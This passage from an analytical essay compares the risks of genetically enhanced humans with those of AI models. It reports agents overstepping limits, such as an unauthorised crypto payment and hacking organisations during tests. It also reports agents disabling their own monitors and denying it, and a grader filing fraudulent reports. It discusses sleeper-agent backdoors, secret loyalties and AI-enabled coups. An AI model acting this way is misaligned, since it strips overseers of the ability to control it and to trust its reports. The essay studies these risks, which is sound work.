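A company can stop an AI program at any moment, go back to a version it saved earlier, or stop making a new one. Mowshowitz reports that in 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced that the company had temporarily slowed some of its most advanced training and put its largest planned run on hold while it tested safeguards. Nobody can pause an enhanced human in this way. Even in prison, a person goes on thinking, learning and making friends.

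Restoring an earlier version of a model doesn't undo what the model has already done, however. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that an agent may have finished an action before the monitor raises a concern, and that stopping the agent won't reverse it. Restoring an earlier version also doesn't help if that version already had the flaw. And once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, other people can keep running it whatever the company decides.

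Engineers can also edit a model directly, at least in small ways. Barez and colleagues describe a method that cuts a model's accuracy on a forbidden subject almost to chance while leaving its other abilities largely intact. Another method adjusts the model's internal activity as it runs, for example to make it flatter users less. But these adjustments often stop working when the task changes, and nothing warns the operator when this happens. Editing tools also can't determine what a model ought to value.

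In the mid-twentieth century, American surgeons lobotomised tens of thousands of patients to make them calmer, and left many apathetic or disabled. Drugs are safer, but no drug can remove one bad intention without affecting the rest of the person.

### Copies and their shared flaws

Millidge counts exact copying as an advantage because developers have to get only one mind right, whereas every enhanced person would be different. Copying also makes testing much easier, because developers can put a model through thousands of situations and start afresh each time, which nobody could do with a child. OpenAI ran Astra through more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and found that it drew about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor.

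The result is encouraging, but a model may also draw fewer warnings because it writes down fewer incriminating thoughts. Tests of this size can also miss rare failures. If a model completes n tasks without failing, we can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less often than about 3 times in n. A perfect score on 54,000 tasks would be compatible with one failure in every 18,000. At that rate, a million copies each doing ten tasks a day could fail more than 500 times a day. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

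Every copy of an AI model has the same flaws. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A person might have made similar posts, but not thousands of them.

Copies can also spread quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes about 13 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If every copy kept sending out new ones at that rate, one model could become 49,000 in about three and a half hours. But running them all, at eight chips per copy, would take nearly 400,000 chips, and it is much easier to find and switch off a building full of chips than to find a stolen file.

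People find it hard to keep a secret as a group because they differ from one another, a trait Millidge counts against them. If 100 enhanced people are plotting together and each independently has a 2 percent chance of telling someone in a given year, the chance that nobody talks is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent, in the first year and below 2 percent over two years. A hundred copies of one model would be much more likely to all talk or all keep quiet.

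### What happened to oversight in 2026

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Most dated from May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. Forlini reports that in one case, a model used a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made an unauthorised payment. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission and decided to go ahead because the wallet's details were public. It later considered whether this was ethical, and reasoned that the money was effectively abandoned. In another case, an AI that OpenAI used as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports on its own findings.

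Two cases from October are more worrying because the agents interfered with the monitoring itself. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent turned off alerts to the company's security team, and another removed its own monitor and then denied it. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

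OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the agents' behavior. The agents may have put too much weight on finishing the task, which better training could probably fix. But if they tend to evade oversight, the monitors are least reliable in the situations they were built for.

Martin (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only weeks later, when Hugging Face told it. The company says its monitor would probably have caught the agents, but the monitor wasn't running at the time. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such training and testing.

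METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases from various developers in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both overstepping and deception. Anthropic has also reported that its models hacked three organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. We can't estimate from these cases how often agents misbehave, because agents do an enormous number of tasks and companies choose what to disclose.

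A delay of two or three months is shorter than employers typically take to catch fraud by their employees. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported in 2024 that a typical fraud by an employee lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Unlike OpenAI, fraud investigators rarely get a transcript of what the culprit was thinking. But tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from other employees.

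### Twenty years of warning

Adults would watch enhanced people closely as they grew up. By 20, they would have lived with their families, gone to school, made friends and enemies, and perhaps appeared in court. Even Millidge accepts that the birth of the first cohort would start a known countdown of 10 to 20 years, with some evidence about their behaviour emerging during that time.

Enhanced children's behavior would be useful but imprecise evidence of how they would act as adults. The sociologist Lee Robins followed troubled American children into adulthood and found that nearly all seriously antisocial adults had been antisocial children, but that most antisocial children did not become antisocial adults. Antisocial behavior in a cohort would therefore be hard to interpret. Its absence would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a very clever child might learn to hide cruelty, and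 an ambition to rule may not appear until a person has a chance of gaining power.

A warning is useful only if few enhanced people are born before it comes. At the 10 million births a year that Millidge imagines, 200 million enhanced people would exist by the time the oldest turned 20. A programme that began with 500 children and waited 15 years before creating more would reveal much of the same information while only 500 enhanced people existed. Stopping further births is the nearest equivalent to withdrawing an AI model, and it harms nobody already alive. A funder who insisted on a small first cohort and a long wait would do more for safety than one who paid for better personality tests.

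Everyone else would also gain an advantage as time passed, because enhanced people would grow old and their children would differ from them, whereas a model's files do not age. In a democracy, the majority could outvote enhanced people throughout.

### Whether institutions could keep up

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen doubts whether society could regulate much more capable people well, for reasons beyond the difficulty of catching their lies and punishing them. Because society is used to ordinary people, it might be worse at giving enhanced people good values, offering them friends and suitable work, and understanding what they were doing. Arguments that persuade most people might not persuade them. They might also see a badly run world and decide that it needed urgent, reckless change.

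He was writing about enhanced people who take up dangerous AI research, but the argument applies more broadly. He adds that enforcement might collapse suddenly, rather than weaken gradually, once people who evade a rule get slightly ahead of those who enforce it. He compares this to tax evasion and pirated films. Conflict over enhancement could also distract the governments that were supposed to be watching.

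This worry is partly convincing, since a child on course for an IQ of 175 might win arguments with most adults before leaving primary school. But parents don't pass on values mainly by winning arguments. Children also learn from affection, habit and the wish to be liked, and a clever child needs these as much as any other.

If institutions are badly adapted to people with an IQ of 175, they are even worse adapted to machines. Police and judges know what most people are afraid of losing, but a machine has no family, cannot go to prison and may not care about its reputation.

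### If a tenth of a cohort proved dangerous

Millidge asks what we would do if 10 percent of enhanced people turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. He considers execution, life imprisonment and brainwashing, and thinks we would quickly end up in a dystopia.

If a tenth of a cohort of 49,000 were dangerous, that would be 4,900 people. Suppose psychologists had a test that flagged 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others. These rates are optimistic, since a brilliant sociopath would presumably try to pass.

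| Share of the cohort that is dangerous | Dangerous people flagged | Dangerous people missed | Harmless people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,410 | 490 | 4,410 | 50% |
| 1% | 441 | 49 | 4,851 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 44 | 5 | 4,895 | 1% |

Even in Millidge's case, a government that locked up everyone the test flagged would imprison one innocent person for every guilty one and leave 490 plotters free. Real tests are no better. Fazel and colleagues (2012) combined studies of nearly 25,000 people and found that only 41 percent of those rated as a moderate or high risk for violence later committed any.

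Governments have tried locking people up for what they might do. From 2005, English courts could hold certain offenders indefinitely if they seemed dangerous. Ministers expected about 900 such prisoners, but judges imposed the sentence more than 8,000 times before Parliament abolished it in 2012. Those prisoners had at least committed a crime, whereas enhanced people who had done nothing would have the same rights as anyone else. Once they were born, the only legitimate way to correct them would be through ordinary law: investigation, evidence of an offence, a trial and a proportionate sentence.

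Ordinary law could do more than Millidge suggests. Plotting a coup is already a crime, so police could act before it began. The other 44,100 members of the cohort would be just as clever and would have good reason to help, since the public would blame them too. A government could also keep suspects from running its army or its power stations. These measures might well contain 4,900 dangerous people, but probably not the 20 million that Millidge's programme would produce in 20 years if a tenth of its children were dangerous.

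A company can withdraw a model on suspicion alone, even if there is a 50 percent chance that the suspicion is wrong, because a mistake would cost money but would not imprison an innocent person. Most people see nothing wrong with deleting a faulty model, though Millidge wonders whether they are right. The question would be much harder if models turned out to have feelings.

A developer that is free to withdraw a model may still be unwilling to. When OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the model for paying customers within days. The company also released Astra after reporting that it was harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that bad publicity may not be enough to make developers keep their models readable.

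## What changes when enhanced people build or command machines

When an AI model is suspect, employees of the company that built it usually decide whether to withdraw it, and some of those employees might one day be enhanced. Enhanced people might also work out how to make AI safe, speed up the development of dangerous AI, or use AI to take power. Funding enhancement therefore also changes the risk from machines.

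### Halting AI first and enhancing researchers second

Yudkowsky and Soares want the world to stop developing the most capable AI and then give enhanced researchers a long time to solve alignment. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say the problem looks solvable, but not by people at their present ability, who cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only feels right. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who often believed they could turn lead into gold. Failed experiments eventually corrected the alchemists, but a failed attempt at superintelligence might kill everyone.

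Some hope that people a step or two beyond Einstein would fool themselves much less often. Einstein worked out general relativity from a few hints, long before satellite clocks made its effects obvious. Enhanced researchers might notice when they were rationalising, and might eventually be right about which of their ideas would work. That is a lot to hope for, given the evidence that intelligent people are about as prone as anyone else to favour what they already believe, though nobody has tested people that far above the normal range.

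Many AI researchers would rather ask AI to solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human scientists would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Answers were easier to check when AI systems solved open problems in mathematics in 2026, because mathematicians and computers can check a proof. But unenhanced officials could not check an enhanced researcher's answer to alignment either, so they would have to trust the researcher. The plan therefore depends heavily on the claim that humans come "pre-aligned".

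Yudkowsky and Soares say the enhancement plan would fail during an AI race. It needs many enhanced researchers working for years or decades, and they do not expect such people to beat the AI industry in a six-year race. They see enhancement as one of several options worth funding after a halt, and say that people who dislike it can still support the halt.

The halt on AI would have to last 30 to 50 years if the first enhanced adults started work 20 to 30 years after funding began and then needed another 10 to 20 years to finish it. A treaty can survive that long, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has since 1970. But India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since then, and the halt might fail if a single country broke it.

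### Whether greater intelligence would help in general

Benson-Tilsen makes a broader case in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, starting with the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006 to expose bias towards the status quo. Under this test, people who think raising something would be bad must either accept that lowering it would be good or explain why the present level is best. Benson-Tilsen argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be ideal, so raising it would probably help. He admits that this is not really a proof.

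The first step is the weak one. A world with fewer brilliant people would probably build dangerous AI later, giving governments more time to prevent it. Someone who thinks AI research depends heavily on rare talent can therefore say, without contradiction, that lower intelligence would reduce this danger, even if it would be terrible for medicine.

Benson-Tilsen offers another answer to the test in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where he argues against his own position. Whatever ability society has to regulate dangerous technology has adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change might weaken it. This gives the present level a special status that it would otherwise lack under the test. But the argument applies mainly to rapid change, and genetic enhancement would give institutions about 20 years to prepare for each new generation.

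Benson-Tilsen also expects enhancement to weaken the motive for building dangerous AI. People want such AI partly because it might cure diseases and make energy and housing cheap, and they would have less reason to risk building it if millions of geniuses were already working on these problems. The argument is sound, but it depends on the geniuses arriving first, and AI will probably be far more capable by the time enhanced people grow up.

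He adds that cleverer AI researchers might see the danger for themselves, and that those who did not would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who were obviously more able and knew more about AI. The evidence so far is mixed. Bengio and Christiano helped create modern AI and now warn about it, but many researchers of similar ability have heard the same warnings and continue to build it.

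### Why AI research might gain more than safety does

The counter-case in *HIA and X-risk part 2* starts from the claim that extra intelligence helps most where progress depends on difficult ideas, and less where it depends on money, time or persuasion. Theoretical AI research, which one person can do on an ordinary computer, would therefore speed up a great deal. Large training runs depend more on money and chips, but the high pay and status they offer would attract enhanced people.

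Regulation would speed up much less. Campaigners already know how to explain the danger, but explaining it takes a lot of work. Voters and politicians need time to understand it, and diplomats need time to negotiate. Most of these people would be unenhanced, so they would work no faster than they do now.

Benson-Tilsen suspects that alignment would also gain less than AI research would. An AI researcher can try an idea, see whether the system improves, and combine it with many others if it does. In alignment, he argues, the most important problems will appear only in systems more capable than today's, and a new insight often just rules out a promising approach. A thousand fairly clever people working in parallel could therefore do a lot for AI research, whereas alignment would benefit mainly from a few extraordinary people.

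This description of alignment is less accurate than it used to be, because researchers can now study misbehaviour in real systems and have some methods that work, such as inoculation prompting. But if he is even partly right, a funder faces an awkward choice between giving large gains to a few people, which would help alignment most, and giving small gains to many, which would best protect against a ruling elite.

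He also suggests that enhancement might push rivals to build AI faster. AI companies might fear that enhanced people would replace them or shut them down, and a government might rush to build AI if another country was enhancing its people and not sharing the technology. Companies would probably not speed up much, because they are already racing one another and a child born in 2030 could not compete with them until about 2050. It is more plausible that governments would, since they plan further ahead and often assume the worst about a rival's secret programme.

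Enhanced theorists could also undermine the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its chips and electricity use, but they can't easily find someone thinking about better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. Suppose this requirement fell at a quarter of that rate during a halt, because researchers could not run large experiments. After 10 years, a training run that now takes 100,000 chips would take about 7,400. After 40 years, it would take about three. These savings must have some limit, but nobody knows where it is, so a ban on large data centres might not work for as long as the plan requires.

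### A race with invented numbers

Suppose that, at the present pace, alignment would take 40 more years of work and building dangerous AI would take 30. The time each actually takes is that figure divided by the speed-up. The table assumes, unrealistically, that the speed-up starts immediately.

| Speed-up of alignment | Speed-up of AI | Years until alignment is solved | Years until dangerous AI | Which comes first |
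|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40 | 30 | AI, by 10 years |
| 2 times | 2 times | 20 | 15 | AI, by 5 years |
| 1.25 times | 2 times | 32 | 15 | AI, by 17 years |
| 2 times | 1.6 times | 20 | 19 | AI, by about 1 year |
| 2 times | 1.25 times | 20 | 24 | Alignment, by 4 years |

Doubling the speed of both AI and alignment work halves the gap between them but does not change which comes first. For alignment to come first, its speed-up has to be more than a third larger than AI's, since 40 divided by 30 is 1.33. Enhancement that helps alignment only a little more than it helps AI is therefore not enough to make it safe. Benson-Tilsen adds that building an aligned AI powerful enough to protect the world would probably require many of the same advances as building a dangerous one.

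Enhancement that speeds up all research equally can do harm, because some other kinds of work do not speed up at all. Suppose it takes 20 years to persuade governments to sign a treaty on AI, and dangerous AI is 30 years away at the present pace of research. Governments would then sign the treaty 10 years before dangerous AI arrives. If enhancement doubles the pace of research, dangerous AI arrives in 15 years, five years before the treaty is signed.

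In reality the enhanced researchers would start late, perhaps 25 years from now, and dangerous AI may be much closer than 30 years. Suppose it needs only five more years of work, and governments halt that work today. Without enhancement, the halt would have to last 35 years for alignment to be finished before dangerous AI arrived. With enhancement, ordinary researchers would do 25 years' worth of alignment work while the children grew up, and enhanced researchers working twice as fast would do the remaining 15 years' worth in seven and a half. But some enhanced people would speed up AI work once the halt ended, so the halt would have to last just over 30 years. If they made both fields ten times faster, it would have to last about 26.

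On these numbers, enhancement shortens the halt by five to nine years, and most of the plan's benefit comes from the halt itself. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably object to the assumption that ordinary researchers could solve alignment in 40 years. If those researchers could never solve it, no halt would be long enough without enhancement or some other new source of ability. How much their plan needs enhancement therefore depends on whether ordinary researchers would solve alignment slowly or not at all.

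### Three ways to take power with AI

People don't need a higher IQ to use AI for a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could do it, and Davidson explains them in the Cognitive Revolution interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

In the simplest case, called singular loyalty, AI systems openly obey one person. A head of state might order the construction of a robot army that follows his commands, dismiss the officers who objected, and send the robots to surround the seat of government. If people went on strike, machines would do their jobs. Davidson thinks it is unclear whether American law forbids a president to build such an army, because the people who wrote the law did not have this technology in mind.

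An AI with a secret loyalty seems to obey the law but serves someone else. Davidson imagines a company whose AI has taken over its research. The chief executive fears that the government will seize the technology, so he or she has the AI build a secret loyalty into its successors. Those successors later build the same loyalty into the military equipment they design.

Researchers have already made crude versions, known as sleeper agents. One might write safe computer code until it sees that the year is 2026, and then write code with security flaws. Davidson is not very worried about systems that wait for a password, because an army could garble the password by rewording every instruction. He is much more worried about a system that would behave like a human spy and choose when to act.

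The third way, exclusive access, does not require anyone to give AI control of an army. A company with a lead of a few months might automate its research and use those months to get far ahead. Its leaders could then divert 1 percent of its computing power to running millions of copies of the AI and ask them how to seize power. They might do this before anyone outside the company knew there was a danger.

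Davidson thinks the danger rises sharply when machines can replace people instead of just helping them. A president whose soldiers use AI still needs them to obey, but a president with a robot army does not need soldiers. He puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10 percent over the next 30 years, compared with perhaps 2 percent for a coup without AI. These are personal estimates, not calculations. He does not think anyone is planning such a coup today, but he expects ambitious people to move towards one gradually, telling themselves at each step that somebody worse would otherwise take control.

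Strong competition between AI companies would make secret loyalty and exclusive access harder, since rivals could detect a hidden allegiance and no group would be far ahead. Competition would do little to prevent singular loyalty, because a government needs only one supplier. To prevent singular loyalty, Davidson wants military AI to follow the law instead of an individual, and wants several groups to share control of it.

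### What higher intelligence would add

With AI, an enhanced elite would no longer need soldiers and allies. But neither would any other small group, and AI would also supply much of the intelligence that enhancement was meant to provide. Someone who commands a million copies of a system as good as the best human experts would gain little from being a better strategist.

A coup plotter's position would matter more than their IQ. If 1 percent of people gained 30 IQ points, they would still hold only about 6 percent of top posts, on the rough calculation used earlier. Enhancement on this scale would therefore affect who might attempt a coup more than how likely a coup was.

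Human intelligence would matter more before machines became better than people at engineering. Suppose five independent teams inspect a military system for hidden loyalties, and each has a 30 percent chance of finding one. The chance that all five miss it is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. If an enhanced engineer hid the loyalty so well that each team had only a 10 percent chance, all five would miss it about 59 percent of the time. Enhanced inspectors could raise the chance of detection again, provided that at least some of them worked for someone other than the engineer's employer.

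A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that anyone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust the AI to seize power, and cannot easily use other people to keep it under control at the same time. This would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to keep the power for itself. If the AI did hand power to the plotter, the commenter adds, that would be a sign that alignment was working. So a policy that makes human coups harder also closes off one route to a machine takeover. An enhanced plotter might be better at noticing that the AI had plans of its own, but might also be so confident of avoiding betrayal that they took a risk that would deter anyone else.

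Higher intelligence would add most to the danger in the plan to halt AI and then enhance researchers. If governments let only one enhanced team build superintelligence, they would deliberately be giving that team exclusive access to it. Davidson warns that pooling a country's computing power and talent in a single project would make a coup much easier. In addition to the safeguards that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, it would help to have a second enhanced team, recruited and paid separately, with the authority to inspect everything the first one did. It would also help to let several governments each keep the power to shut down the computers.

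### People joined to machines

Some companies hope to connect people directly to AI, which would make it hard to say whether a threat came from an enhanced person or a machine. The technology is still mainly medical. In November 2026 the US drug regulator approved the first "pivotal" trial by Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). The results of a pivotal trial can support an application to sell a device. Neuralink's will test whether the implant helps people with ALS, a disease that gradually causes paralysis. More than 30 people had already taken part in the company's studies. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, points out that the regulator has approved the trial, not the implant, which is still experimental.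 Only about a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted brain interface of any kind in clinical trials, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026).

Neuralink's implants restore lost abilities but do not yet give anyone new ones. According to the company's own figures, reported in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), an able-bodied person using a mouse conveys 8 to 10 bits of information a second. (A bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice.) Several people with implants have reached that range, and one has exceeded it. Some have typed as fast as 40 words a minute, about the speed of an average typist.

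Merge Labs has a more ambitious long-term mission, which OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded Merge in a personal capacity. Merge has raised $252 million, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, but Infobae reports that the company has not said what products it will offer.

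Three of Merge's founders previously worked on reading the brain with ultrasound, which detects changes in blood flow. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, explains that these changes lag brain cell activity by one or two seconds, and that systems that both read and stimulate the brain are only at the proof-of-concept stage. The delay would make it hard for a person to supervise a fast-moving AI through such a link, because the AI could take many actions before the person's objection reached it.

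Even a slow brain-computer link can control a powerful machine. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a prototype that lets a user start an AI agent by thinking "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, according to NTN24's *Neuralink de Elon Musk lanza novedoso chip que permite la comunicación* (2026). The agent runs on Grok, a model from another of Musk's companies. At 40 words a minute, a 20-word instruction takes half a minute, and then the agent does the work. Someone with a keyboard could give the same instruction just as quickly, so for now a person with an implant is no more dangerous than anyone else who can use the same AI.

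AI already makes it less clear who is speaking when someone communicates through a brain implant. Bradford Smith, the first person with ALS to receive Neuralink's implant, cannot talk. t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt* reports that Grok suggests replies for him in conversation and drafted some of his public posts. This lets him communicate much faster, but a person who approves drafts to save time may gradually come to express the model's opinions instead of his own. Merge's approach could increase this risk, because OpenAI expects AI to interpret users' intentions from limited and noisy signals. If the AI guessed wrongly, or its maker had given it a secret loyalty, thousands of users might act on intentions that were not quite their own.

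Vance writes in *The Merge* that Musk thinks implants point to a future in which humans and machines become one. If that happens, we could ask what would remain if we switched off the artificial part. If an ordinary person with the same aims would remain, the danger is a human with a powerful tool, and the usual protections against coups apply. If the artificial part would carry on with its plans after the person had died or changed their mind, it should be treated as an AI. But switching it off to find out might be impossible to justify. Smith relies on his implant to communicate, and someone who had used one since childhood might rely on it to think, so a court could not order the machine paused without injuring the person.
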